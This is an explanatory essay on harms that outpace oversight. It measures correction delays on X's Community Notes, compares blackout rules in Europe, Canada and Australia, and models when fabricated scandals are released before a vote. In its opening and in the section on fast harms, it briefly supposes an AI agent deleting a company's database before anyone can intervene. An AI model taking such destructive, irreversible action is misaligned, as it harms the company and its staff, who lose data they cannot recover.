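# AI harms that outrun oversight, and what election blackout periods teach about them

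## How a harm can outrun its correction

On the eve of Chicago's 2023 mayoral election, a fake video circulated in which one of the candidates appeared to speak provocatively about the police, according to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* (2024). Voters had only hours to find out that it was false.

The video was a deepfake, which is realistic audio, imagery or video made or altered by AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. It belongs to a wider class of harms that are mostly done before anyone can establish what happened and respond. Elections had this problem long before AI, and many countries respond with a blackout period, a fixed time around a vote when the law forbids certain communication, such as campaigning, advertising or publishing polls. AI systems now cause the same problem outside elections, where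 there is no polling day. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can delete a company's records before a person has read the first alert. Whether blackout periods offer a useful model for such cases depends on why corrections come late.

### Four steps, two lags

To stop or repair a harm, people must detect it, verify what happened, decide on a response and act. Detecting and verifying make up the verification lag, the time between a harmful event or claim and a reliable finding of what happened or whether the claim is true. Deciding and acting make up the response lag, the time between that finding and an action that stops or repairs the harm. Oversight is too slow when the two lags together last longer than it takes for most of the damage to occur.

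Speeding up one step may achieve little, because what matters is the total time a correction takes. The UK's Electoral Commission is building an AI system to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting, as Ball (2026) reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, cited a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which Catherine Connolly, the candidate who went on to win, seemed to withdraw and call the vote off. The three hours would cover only detection. The candidate would still have to show that the video was fake, a platform would have to decide whether to label or remove it, and the correction would have to reach the people who had watched it. Outside elections, even detection can be slow, since reporting deadlines for AI incidents are often days long.

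### How fast a post spreads, and how fast a note arrives

The best measurements of how fast harms spread and how fast corrections follow come from X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers in its Community Notes program write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. X publishes the data, so researchers can measure how long each step takes.

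Suppose that the flow of new views to a post halves every h hours. The share of all its views that it has already received by time t is then

1 − 2^(−t/h)

which comes to half after one half-life, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) give values for both letters in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They collected minute-by-minute repost counts for the first 36 hours of 237,677 English-language posts that had attracted notes between October 2022 and June 2024. Posts that ended up with a public note had on average received half of their reposts by 6.25 hours, and the note appeared after a median of 18.1 hours. That delay is about 2.9 half-lives, and 1 − 2^(−2.9) is 0.87, so roughly 87% of the spreading is over by the time the typical note appears.

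The published version of the study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026), compared posts before and after a note appeared with similar posts that never got one, and found that notes cut later reposts by 61.2%. But a 61% cut to the remaining 13% of reposts is only about 8% of the total.

The 87% is uncertain because it depends on the delay and the half-life. The delay varies between samples. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median of 15.6 hours for English-language posts between March 2024 and March 2025, which would give 82%. The choice of half-life matters much more. Chuai and colleagues counted reposts, but people see a post far more often than they repost it. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a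 Tweet*, tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes. With that half-life, almost all views would come within 18 hours, and 79% would come before even the British three-hour alert, compared with 28% using the longer half-life. The longer one is probably more accurate for a successful fake, because Pfeffer and colleagues sampled ordinary tweets, and the median tweet in their larger sample had seven views after half an hour.

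The formula also assumes that spread dies away smoothly, which can be checked. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. For each of the 6,757 that received a public note they built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of posts without notes whose earlier history matched, to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Notes cut reposts by 46.1% from the moment they appeared, but by only 11.6% over the whole life of the post. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of reposts still to come when the note arrived, about a quarter. The same division works for fast and slow notes separately:

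| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Implied share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

With a half-life of 6.25 hours, the formula would leave about 14% of a post's spread still to come in the middle of the 12–23 hour band, but these estimates imply 28%. So real posts seem to have a longer tail, which would make a late note somewhat more useful than the worked example suggests, though slow-spreading posts may also be the ones that draw late notes. However, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cite an estimate that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours, which is almost exactly what the formula gives. Together, these figures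 suggest that roughly 70% to 90% of the spread happens before the typical correction.

Most of the delay comes from turning a suspicion into an agreed finding. Detection adds very little: *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of the misleading posts in its sample had drawn a comment disputing them before anyone wrote the first Community Note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note, and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes.

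AI has since sped up the writing of notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program at X, describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* an AI writer that produced 52% of the notes X showed publicly in June 2026. Where it and another writer both proposed a note, the AI was first on 60% of posts. But people still decide which notes the public sees, and Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing notes to rating them. They propose reusing notes. They took claims that had earned notes on X during one week in May 2026 and looked for the same claims on Bluesky, a smaller network. Of 916 matching posts, 438 appeared when a helpful note already existed, so in principle a correction could have been shown immediately. Reusing notes could therefore help with recurring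 falsehoods, but not with a new fake on the eve of a vote, because no note about it would exist yet.

Raters also find it hardest to agree on contested politics. De la Fuente and colleagues looked at the 25 proposed notes with the most votes around the 2024 US elections and judged 11 of them accurate and necessary; X had published two of those 11. Professional fact-checkers don't need strangers to agree, but in a review of 21 studies, *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) concluded that they are even slower.

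### Three kinds of fast harm

The spread of a misleading post slows even if no one intervenes. Other harms develop differently over time, so how much damage an hour of delay allows depends on the kind of harm.

Some harms can only be prevented if a correction comes before a deadline. In an election, that depends on the scrutiny window, the time available to check a claim between its release and the vote it is meant to influence. A correction that arrives after the polls close may still clear a candidate's name, but it can't inform anyone's vote. The R Street Institute would leave most correcting to campaigns and election officials, and cites a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, which officials and reporters exposed quickly. That approach needs a window long enough to expose a fake and get the correction to voters. A fake that surfaces the night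 before the vote, like the one that reached voters in Buenos Aires in 2025, may not leave enough time.

Other harms grow for as long as nobody stops them. An intruder in a computer network uses the first machine to reach the next. If the number of compromised machines doubles every d hours, a delay of L hours multiplies the damage by 2^(L/d). With a doubling time of one hour, a team that responds after three hours faces an eighth of the damage it would face after six. Each hour of delay adds more damage than the one before, at least until the attacker runs out of machines. With a post, the early hours matter most. In the worked example above, a correction at hour two instead of hour three catches another 8% of the spread, while one at hour 17 instead of hour 18 catches less than 2%, so after a day there is little reason to hurry.

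Some harms are complete at once. An AI agent with the right permissions can delete a database with one command. Even if engineers detect and understand the deletion immediately, that won't bring the data back. Only precautions taken beforehand can help, such as keeping a backup or never giving the agent permission to delete the database.

Speed and irreversibility are separate properties. A company that loses its database in two seconds and restores last night's copy by lunchtime has suffered a fast harm but undone most of the damage. Asbestos did slow, permanent harm. Workers breathed the fibres for years, the disease often took decades to appear, and no treatment undoes the scarring of the lungs. There was plenty of time to verify that harm before most of it happened, and the failure lay in deciding and acting. The case for restricting something before the facts are established is strongest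 when the harm is both fast and hard to undo, because a slow harm leaves time to check and a reversible one may be better repaired afterwards.

### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Law has two broad ways to control a risk. It can set rules in advance for what people may do, or it can make them pay afterward for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), based on four considerations.

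One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who understands the risks better. If the people running an activity know more than a regulator does, liability has the advantage because it lets them choose the precautions. A second factor is whether they could pay for the harm in full, since a firm with few assets has little reason to fear a judgment. A third is the chance that they would never be sued, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to them. The last is administrative cost, which tends to favour liability because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise everybody.

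Liability weakens when a party can't pay for all the harm it causes or may escape suit. Suppose a party with $1 million in assets causes $10 million in harm, and there is an even chance that anyone sues successfully. Its expected bill is $500,000, a twentieth of the damage, so if it looks only at its own costs, it will take precautions suited to that smaller sum. Regulation falls short because regulators have imperfect information. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best.

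Shavell's list omits speed for good reason, because liability works through anticipation. A driver slows down today because of a lawsuit that might take years, even though the crash itself would last only a second. So a harm's speed does not by itself defeat liability. Liability works less well when the person responsible is anonymous, abroad or penniless, which is true of many makers of election fakes but fewer AI companies. For the fakes, two of the four considerations favour a rule set in advance. Knowledge counts against one, because on the eve of a vote no authority knows reliably which claims are false. A rule that depends only on the date avoids that problem, but it also catches true claims.

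Liability also works only if money can make up for what the victim lost. A court can award damages to a candidate defamed by a fake. The voters who believed the fake were harmed too, but their loss is spread over thousands of people and has no market price, and nobody can prove how any of them would otherwise have voted.

The obvious alternative is to hold the election again, as Romania did. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in polls, led the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president's office released intelligence documents that described coordinated promotion of Georgescu on the platform. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the court annulled the whole election.

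Verifying, deciding and acting had taken twelve days, which was quick for a court but far too slow for the first round. The repair took much longer. Romanians did not elect a president until 18 May 2025, almost six months after the first round, and they chose from a different field because the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing again. The court had also been unable to establish how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed. If it changed only a few, the annulment took a valid result away from more than nine million voters. Elena Lasconi, who had come second in November and lost her place in the run-off through no fault of her own, stood again in May and received less than 3% of the vote.

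## What election blackouts forbid, and the reasons given for them

Romania's court acted only after people had voted. A blackout takes effect earlier and restricts everyone it covers, whether or not they have said anything false.

Countries differ widely in what they forbid. The *Consultation Document* (2024) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, compared the rules in 31 jurisdictions (the EU's members and four other countries). Ten had no restriction, five restricted only opinion polls, and nine imposed a silence of roughly a day. These counts are uncertain because there is no agreed definition of a silence period. The regulator listed Lithuania as having no restriction, for example, but on the next page quoted a European Parliament briefing stating that Lithuania restricts canvassing.

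### Five kinds of blackout

Most of the rules take one of five forms.

| Form | Example | When it applies | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign silence | Poland | From the start of the day before the vote until the polls close, about 45 hours | Everyone |
| Ban on publishing polls | Italy | The last 15 days before the vote | Anyone who publishes |
| Embargo on early results | United Kingdom (exit polls) | Until the polls close | Anyone who publishes |
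| Pause on paid advertising | Australia | From the end of Wednesday until the polls close on Saturday, about 66 hours | Licensed television and radio broadcasters |
| Limits on government announcements | United Kingdom | About six weeks before a general election | Ministers and civil servants |

Campaign silence forbids campaigning itself. Poland's version bans meetings, rallies, demonstrations and electioneering in general, as well as new poll results. A rule that broad can apply to ordinary voters. In Slovenia, a court convicted someone for recommending an interview on Facebook during the silence, and the country's Supreme Court explained in 2016 that not every opinion is propaganda.

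Italy's two-week poll ban is unusually long, and it applies even to polls finished before it began. Campaigning continues until a separate one-day ban on "political propaganda" starts. Parties can still commission polls during those two weeks, so campaign staff may know who is ahead when voters do not.

Britain counts its votes after the polls close, so exit polls are the only early results anyone could publish. Section 66A of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it a crime to publish one while people are still voting. The limits on central government announcements rest on convention and official guidance rather than an Act of Parliament. They are meant to stop ministers from launching new or controversial initiatives that would help their own party. In 2024 they began on 25 May for the election on 4 July. They do not restrict campaigning by candidates, including ministers who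 are standing again.

Australia's blackout applies only to election advertisements on broadcast media, which the Broadcasting Services Act 1992 defines as those for which the broadcaster receives money or something else of value. News reports, interviews and commentary therefore continue up to the vote, as do paid advertisements in newspapers and online.

### Three reasons, and which of them concern checking

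The best-known justification for a blackout is that it gives voters time to think. The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* (2020) defines the silence period as a short time before the election, usually a day, in which people can "absorb and digest" what they have heard from the campaigns and then choose without pressure. This definition doesn't mention false claims, and voters might want the time even if everything they had heard was true.

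Another justification is equality, usually between campaigns. Without a blackout, a rich party could buy up the last evening's advertising slots, or a government could announce a tax cut two days before the vote. "Equality" also often refers to a separate idea, equality between voters, which holds that someone who votes at eight in the evening should not know things that someone who voted at eight in the morning could not have known.

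The remaining justification is protection from claims that nobody can answer in time. The regulator Coimisiún na Meán said Ireland's blackout was partly meant to keep information from spreading widely just before a vote if it was unverified or hard to verify, or if its significance was hard to judge. Even a genuine leaked document can mislead people who have one evening to work out what it means.

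Of these reasons, only the worry about late claims that no one has time to answer depends on verification lag. If anyone could check any claim instantly, voters might still want a day's peace, the rich party could still buy the advertising slots, and people voting in the evening could still know more than people who voted in the morning. A country can therefore have other good reasons for a blackout, and evidence that the blackout fails to stop late falsehoods does not refute them.

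The argument that late claims can't be answered before the vote supports some kinds of blackout much better than others. It gives almost no support to an embargo on results, because a true count from another region influences people because it is true, and faster checking would not change that. The argument is a little stronger for exit polls, which can be wrong, but the main objection to publishing them early would apply even if they were perfectly accurate.

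The need for time to check claims does support a short ban on new polls. A poll looks scientific, and a reader can't tell from the headline whether the sample was any good. Someone has to look at who was asked, what the question was and how the pollster weighted the answers. But a restriction meant to allow for checking should last about as long as checking takes. The median Community Note on X appeared about 18 hours after the post it corrected, and even a slower review of a poll shouldn't need more than a few days. That makes Italy's fifteen-day ban hard to justify, particularly for old polls that experts have already examined. The Venice Commission has warned against very long poll bans, citing those of seven days in Cyprus and fourteen in Slovakia.

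The British limits on announcements last six weeks, which is plenty of time to analyse a spending promise, so they make more sense as a way to stop the government from using its office to campaign.

Campaign silence is the difficult case because it stops law-abiding campaigners not only from making new claims at the last minute but also from answering other people's. The US Supreme Court rejected Alabama's election-day version for that reason in *Mills v. Alabama* in 1966. Of the five forms, a pause on paid advertising fits the argument best because it removes one way of spreading a late claim to a mass audience and leaves reporters free to investigate and rebut whatever gets out. The Australian version binds only broadcasters, however, so a campaign can still put a dubious advertisement online.

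### How Canada's Supreme Court weighed the reasons

Canada's highest court has ruled on one blackout of each kind, a poll ban defended mainly as giving time for checking and a results embargo defended as keeping voters equal. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, but the government may limit it if it can show that its aim is important and that the limit serves that aim, restricts expression no more than necessary, and does more good than harm.

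The poll ban ran from midnight on the Friday before the election until the polls closed. It covered only new polls, so newspapers could still discuss older ones. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to three in *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998).

Justice Michel Bastarache, who wrote for the majority, dismissed the idea that voters needed a rest from polls before voting. The law had to presume that they were mature enough to cope. He accepted that giving people time to scrutinise a late and possibly inaccurate poll was an important aim, but the ban failed because it went further than that aim required. It suppressed good polls along with bad ones when many voters most wanted them, and the government had little evidence that inaccurate polls had misled many voters. By the last weekend, most people have seen several polls and can tell when one differs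 from the rest. Parliament could instead have required pollsters to publish their methods.

Justice Charles Gonthier, dissenting, thought that this alternative did not address the problem. If a poll comes out on the last weekend, publishing the sample size does not help much, because experts still need time to examine the poll and voters still need time to hear their conclusions. He considered a three-day delay a modest burden by comparison.

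Both judges took verification lag seriously, but they disagreed over whether the law should shorten it by requiring disclosure or ban polls published too late to be checked. For a poll published on the Friday before a Monday election, disclosure is probably enough, and it restricts speech much less than a blackout does. For one published on Sunday night, Gonthier's argument for a blackout is stronger.

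In the second case, Paul Bryan of British Columbia posted the results from 32 districts in Atlantic Canada on a website on the night of the November 2000 federal election, while people further west were still voting. Section 329 of the Canada Elections Act prohibited this. He had announced his plan beforehand, and the elections commissioner had warned him. A court fined him $1,000, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *R. v. Bryan* (2007).

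This time the blackout survived, by five votes to four. Bastarache, now on the side of the restriction, held that Parliament could protect what he called informational equality, meaning that no group of voters should have general access to information that others lacked when they voted. He admitted that damage to public confidence is hard to measure, and relied on "logic and reason" and some social science, including a 2005 survey in which 70% of Canadians thought this kind of equality important. The burden was also small, since the embargo lasted two or three hours and affected only people who voted late. Justice Morris Fish, who agreed with the result, stressed that the law only delayed the news and did not suppress it permanently.

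Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the four dissenters, who included Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, a member of the majority in the poll case. They called the embargo an excessive response to a harm that the government had not properly proved. Canada had already staggered its voting hours, so most polls closed at nearly the same time and only the Atlantic results could reach western voters early. An expert witness had testified that early results do not affect turnout unless they reveal who has won or will win, and the Atlantic results covered too few districts to do that, 32 out of 301. The dissenters also did not consider the delay harmless, because they believed Canadians were entitled to know whom they had elected as soon as possible.

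The dissent had the stronger argument about the evidence. The survey showed that Canadians liked the principle, but not that results from Newfoundland had changed anyone's vote or made anyone lose faith in the election. But if unequal information is unfair in itself, the government doesn't need to prove a further effect. That, and the embargo's much shorter length, may explain why it survived on weaker evidence of harm than the poll ban. A government that defends a blackout as time for checking has a harder task, because it has to show that there is something to check, that checking would otherwise come too late, and that no faster method would work.

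### What wears blackouts down

A Canadian royal commission on elections wrote in 1991 that telephones, fax machines, satellites and American border stations had already made the embargo obsolete. The majority in *Bryan* relied on the same commission's report for the principle that voters should have equal information. At the 2011 election, Canadians used Twitter to defy the embargo, and a hashtag urging people to tweet the results became the site's top trend that night. The government announced in January 2012 that it would repeal the embargo, which the responsible minister called unenforceable, and Parliament did so in 2014, seven years after the ruling in *Bryan*. Canada still bans election advertising on polling day.

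Other blackouts have the same problem with foreign websites. According to the *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe*, many breaches of campaign silence come from sites outside the country's jurisdiction, and people in Cyprus, Malta and Ukraine do not always respect the silence on social networks. Spain bans all media, including social media, from publishing polls in the last five days before the vote, but publishers get round the ban by putting the figures on sites abroad. In the few countries that try to apply a silence online, Coimisiún na Meán found low compliance and generally weak enforcement.

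Private messages are even harder to police, because regulators can't see them. Their importance is less clear. In a survey of 1,001 Irish adults that the regulator commissioned in June 2024, 82% used messaging apps and 23% got election news through them, but only 1% called them their most important source. Social media and radio tied as the most common answer, at 18% each. The 1% could be too low, since people may not think of a clip forwarded by a relative as a news source. Even so, the larger gap in most blackouts seems to be on public platforms, where nobody stops breaches that everyone can see.

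A blackout can do some good even if some information gets through. Fish noted in *Bryan* that modern communications had weakened the embargo, but that it still kept early results from reaching everyone. That defence works for information that only a minority will look for, but less well for a sensational fake, which people share without being asked.

Early voting is a problem that better enforcement would not solve. Blackout dates are set relative to polling day, but a growing share of voters vote before then. At Australia's 2025 election, early voting opened on 22 April and the polls closed on 3 May. The advertising blackout covered only the last three of those twelve days. Someone who voted on 22 April had no quiet period. No rule restricted a claim made on 21 April, and there was only one night to scrutinise it before that person voted.

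The blackout could be extended to the whole voting period, but in Australia that would have meant almost two weeks of silence in a campaign of about five weeks. A ban that long would be much harder to defend in a court like Canada's. Early voting makes a lie on the last evening less dangerous, because it can't change votes already cast, but it also spreads a little of that danger to each earlier day of voting.

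### Ireland replaces its blackout, and Australia hesitates

Ireland's blackout applied only to broadcasters. From 2pm on the day before a vote until the polls closed, usually 32 hours later, radio and television could not discuss the issues or the merits of the candidates. Just after 2pm on 7 March 2024, the day before two constitutional referendums, a website published leaked legal advice from the Attorney General to the government. Anyone could read it online, but broadcasters could not examine it on air, and there was little time to establish what it meant. No evidence shows whether it affected the result, but 28% of voters in one referendum and 30% in the other decided on the day before the vote or on the day itself, so there were still people it could have influenced.

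Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, abolished the country's election blackout on radio and television in November 2024. The electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin (2024), had already called the rule "anomalous and open to potential exploitation." The regulator's *Response to Consultation and Decision Paper* (2024) gave two main reasons for ending it. First, silence on radio and television could no longer give people a period of reflection when they spent the evening online. Second, although the rule kept broadcasters from amplifying a late falsehood, it also kept them from correcting one, and that loss outweighed the benefit because the public trusted broadcasters most. The regulator concluded that the blackout was no longer a necessary limit on free speech.

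All seven broadcasters that responded to the consultation wanted the rule removed. The public was less sure. In the regulator's survey, 52% thought the rule ineffective, but only 32% wanted no restrictions, while 41% would have kept the rule unchanged. Among those who wanted some restriction, the most popular reason, chosen by 27%, was that people had already made up their minds by the time the rule applied, which is closer to an argument that the rule is harmless than that it is useful.

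Irish broadcasters now have a duty to take additional care in place of the old silence. Coimisiún na Meán's *Read our Guidelines for broadcast coverage of electoral events* (2025) applies this duty from 7am on the day before voting until the polls close, seven hours longer than the silence lasted. Broadcasters may cover the campaign and any new information, but they must consider whether someone has released a story to mislead, or timed a true one to exaggerate its importance. They still may not discuss polls or speculate about the outcome while people are voting.

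The change gave up most of a bright-line rule, one that people apply by checking a simple fact, such as the time, without judging truth or intent. Editors who once had to check the time must now assess a source's motives at short notice. The regulator had warned during the consultation that a duty of this kind would be harder to follow and enforce. The new duty leaves the decision to people trained to verify stories and lets them broadcast what they find, but it does not make checking faster, so they may not be able to verify a story in time.

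Australia has not repealed its advertising blackout, but the Australian Government (2025) accepted a parliamentary committee's recommendation to remove it, provided the country first adopts a law on truth in political advertising. The committee found the blackout inconsistent because it applied only to broadcasters. It also found that the blackout failed to protect voters from undue influence and that changes in the media and in voting habits had made it outdated. Extending the blackout to all media would also have removed the inconsistency, but policing online advertising looked much harder than lifting the restriction on broadcasters.

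The government's condition would in effect replace a rule about timing with a rule about truth. A truth law could deter campaigns that expect punishment later, and it would apply throughout the campaign, including to the advertisements that early voters see. But an authority would have to find an advertisement false before ordering it off the air. Unless it can do so within hours, an advertisement that first runs on Friday night will have had its effect before the ruling. In that narrow case, the old blackout has an advantage because it keeps the advertisement off the air without a ruling on its truth.

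The blackout was still in force in April 2026, when Free TV, the commercial broadcasters' lobby, called for its abolition in *Parliamentary Inquiry into the 2025 Federal Election* (2026). Free TV's members would gain the advertising revenue, but the committee made the same complaint about unequal treatment. The committee's next inquiry has turned to early voting. In July, The Southern Wire's *An assault on democracy according to inquiry* (2026) reported that the inquiry's interim report recommended a review of pre-poll arrangements. The interim report left the use of generative AI in electoral material for a final report due in November.

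## Why false claims come late, and whether a blackout helps

A blackout aimed at late falsehoods makes sense only if people tend to save false claims for the end of a campaign. Waiting is attractive because nobody will have time to check, but a claim that surfaces the night before a vote also looks suspicious, and some people don't wait. On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before the US presidential election, CBS broadcast a story about George W. Bush's service in the Air National Guard, supported by four documents. Twelve days later, CBS News reported that its source had lied. If the documents had come out in the last week of October, voters might have learned this only after the election.

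In *When to Drop a Bombshell*, Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018) treat deciding when to release a claim as a trade-off between credibility and scrutiny. Their 2016 draft of the paper uses the Bush documents as an example.

### The sender's choice

The model has two players, a typical voter and a sender who wants to damage a candidate. At the start of the campaign, the voter thinks there is some chance the candidate is unfit for office. The sender may come across damaging material at a random moment, which the voter cannot observe. A "good" sender has material that investigation would tend to confirm, and a "bad" sender has material that it would tend to discredit. The sender knows which type it is.

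The sender can release the material immediately, wait, or never release it. Once it is out, reporters and rival campaigns investigate, and the voter's opinion shifts with what they find. The sender cares only about what the voter believes on polling day.

Good and bad senders both want the voter to trust the material when it appears, but a longer investigation helps a good sender and hurts a bad one.

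In the stable outcome, good senders publish as soon as they have material, while bad senders tend to publish later and sometimes never publish. The voter's trust in new claims falls as the election approaches, by just enough to cancel what a bad sender gains from avoiding scrutiny. If both kinds instead published at once, the voter could not use the date to judge whether a claim was true, so a bad sender would gain no trust by going early and would do better to wait. If only good senders published on a particular day, the voter would fully believe anything that came out that day, and bad senders would choose it too.

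A simpler version of the model puts numbers on this. If investigators expose fakes at a constant rate λ, the chance that a fake survives for a time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the voter gives a claim a probability m of being true when it appears, and nobody has exposed it by polling day. The voter's belief then rises to

m / (m + (1 − m)e^(−λt))

because a false claim would have been less likely to last that long.

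The table uses the settings from one of Gratton and colleagues' illustrations, with the campaign stretched to 100 days. The voter begins with a belief of 50%, material reaches senders at an average rate of one piece per campaign, and investigators expose fakes at a rate of two per campaign.

| Day of release | Voter's belief on release | Chance that a fake survives to the vote | Voter's belief if it survives | Average final belief for a bad sender |
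|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 37% | 92% | 34% |
| 75 | 43% | 61% | 56% | 34% |
| 90 | 37% | 82% | 41% | 34% |
| 100 | 34% | 100% | 34% | 34% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, since exposing a fake reduces the voter's belief to zero. A bad sender does equally well on all four days. Staying silent also gives 34%, because a campaign without a scandal makes the voter think better of the candidate. Before day 46, even complete trust would not make up for the risk of exposure, so no fakes appear. A good sender does not fear exposure and prefers day 50 to any later day in the table.

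### Why voters discount late claims only partly

By the last day, about two in three new claims are false. Voters still can't dismiss them all, because some true material turns up late, and outsiders can't tell whether a sender has just found something or has been holding it back.

Eleven days before the 2016 US election, FBI director James Comey announced that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Comey wrote that he had been briefed on the new material only the day before, but critics believed the FBI had held it for weeks, and voters had no way to find out. Nothing came of the reopened case, as Richard Holden, one of the economists behind the model, noted in UNSW's *Vital Signs* (2020).

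In the example, a claim released on day 50 raises the voter's belief from 38% to 81%, one released on day 75 raises it from 35% to 43%, and one released at the last moment has no effect. A fake released on the eve of the vote would therefore do little harm if voters were perfectly rational.

Real voters may be less suspicious. Brody (2019), in *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation*, assumes the opposite, that voters do not know fakes exist and treat them as ordinary news. Even then, a fake works best if released some time before the vote, because its influence needs time to build. In Brody's model, that influence grows steadily while a separate process suppresses it at a rate α, and the best time for release is 1/α before the vote. With α set at five per year, that is about ten weeks, and the fake raises its candidate's chance of winning from 47.3% to 52.8%. Brody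 chose these numbers arbitrarily. A fake that people forget or reject within days would work best if released only days before the vote.

If investigators in the 100-day example worked twice as fast, there would be fewer fakes, but they would come closer to the vote. The share of bad senders who released anything before the vote would fall from 28% to 16%, and the earliest fakes would appear on day 70 instead of day 46. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) models a risky project instead of an election. In that model, the rate of faking also rises without limit as the final deadline approaches, but the news is least reliable earlier, around when faking begins.

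The prediction that bad senders wait also depends on the assumption that every extra bit of doubt about the candidate is equally useful to them. But a campaign that is far behind may need voters to be mostly convinced. In the table, a fake released on day 50 has a 37% chance of producing a belief of 92%, while one released on the last day is certain to leave the belief at 34%. A campaign that is far behind might therefore prefer the early gamble, and Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that their result can fail in such cases.

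### Fifteen scandals and several hundred share offerings

Gratton and colleagues tested whether fakes come later with a list of US presidential scandals compiled by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, which gives the week each one first appeared in the *Washington Post*. They kept scandals from the first terms of the five presidents who sought re-election between 1977 and 2008. That left 15, which they classified using later reporting, court decisions and books. They counted a scandal as real if evidence eventually confirmed wrongdoing or other damaging conduct by the president or people close to him, and as fake if someone won a libel case over it or everyone involved was cleared. The fakes included "Billygate", the 1980 claim that Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence.

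Most of the fake scandals broke in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were scattered across the whole term. If real and fake scandals followed the same pattern, a timing difference this large would still appear about 11% of the time over the full term, so the evidence is weak. For the last 60 weeks the figure is 0.3%, but that test used only ten scandals. Gratton and colleagues' general findings held when they reclassified one ambiguous scandal and restored one they had left out.

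The timing does not prove that anyone waited. Editors might accept weaker stories when an election is close, and opponents might look harder for them. The label "fake" also covers both fabricated recordings and allegations that investigators eventually dismissed, and such allegations may take years to resolve.

The analysis in the 2016 draft covered 1,005 weeks, but new scandals appeared in only 1.6% of them, so it rests on about 16 events. It found that scandals were more common near the beginning and end of a term than in the middle.

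Evidence on presidents' popularity does little to test the model, because it can explain opposite results. The draft cited a study that found more scandals when voters approved of the president, which fits the model because a popular president gives opponents more reason to resort to fakes. The later version cited Nyhan's finding that scandals were more likely when the opposing party's voters disapproved of the president, which also fits because an unpopular president is more likely to have done something wrong.

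For a larger sample, Gratton and colleagues turned to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. A company announces the sale, investors study its prospectus, and trading begins some time later. The company has considerable control over the time between the announcement and the start of trading, and the model predicts that a company will keep it short if it knows its prospects are poor.

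Gratton and colleagues used US offerings from 1983 to 2016 and called a company good if its shares later beat the market. They had 529 companies with three years of results and 403 with five. Companies that went on to do badly had generally left investors less time. But the model makes the stricter prediction that the proportion of bad companies should rise steadily as that time gets shorter. The five-year results were consistent with this prediction, but the three-year results were not. A struggling company may also hurry because it needs the money, and the researchers say they cannot separate that motive from a wish to avoid scrutiny.

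The reasoning behind the model is more persuasive than the data. Someone with a false claim has a clear motive to wait, but we can't tell from fifteen scandals how often people act on it, and companies selling shares are only loosely comparable to people making claims before an election.

### The editor who broke Alabama's silence

Alabama once tried to deal with late claims by banning electioneering on the day of the vote. On 6 November 1962, voters in Birmingham were deciding whether to replace their city commission with a mayor and council. The *Birmingham Post-Herald* carried an editorial that day by its editor, James E. Mills, urging them to make the change. The authorities arrested him for it. Alabama's Supreme Court upheld the law, and its defence amounts to this argument:

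1. Campaigns make confusing charges at the last minute.
2. Nobody can answer those charges, or find out whether they are true, before the vote is over.
3. A ban on electioneering on election day protects voters from them.
4. The ban lasts only a day, so it restricts the press very little.

Alabama's court concluded that the ban was a reasonable limit on free speech.

The federal Supreme Court disagreed in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966). Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found a "fatal flaw" in the claim that the ban protected voters. People could make charges until the last minute of the day before the election, but the law made it a crime to reply on election day, "the only time they can be effectively answered." Black also rejected the idea that a single day hardly mattered, since the law silenced the press when it could have the most influence. He did not deny that late charges happen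 or are hard to answer.

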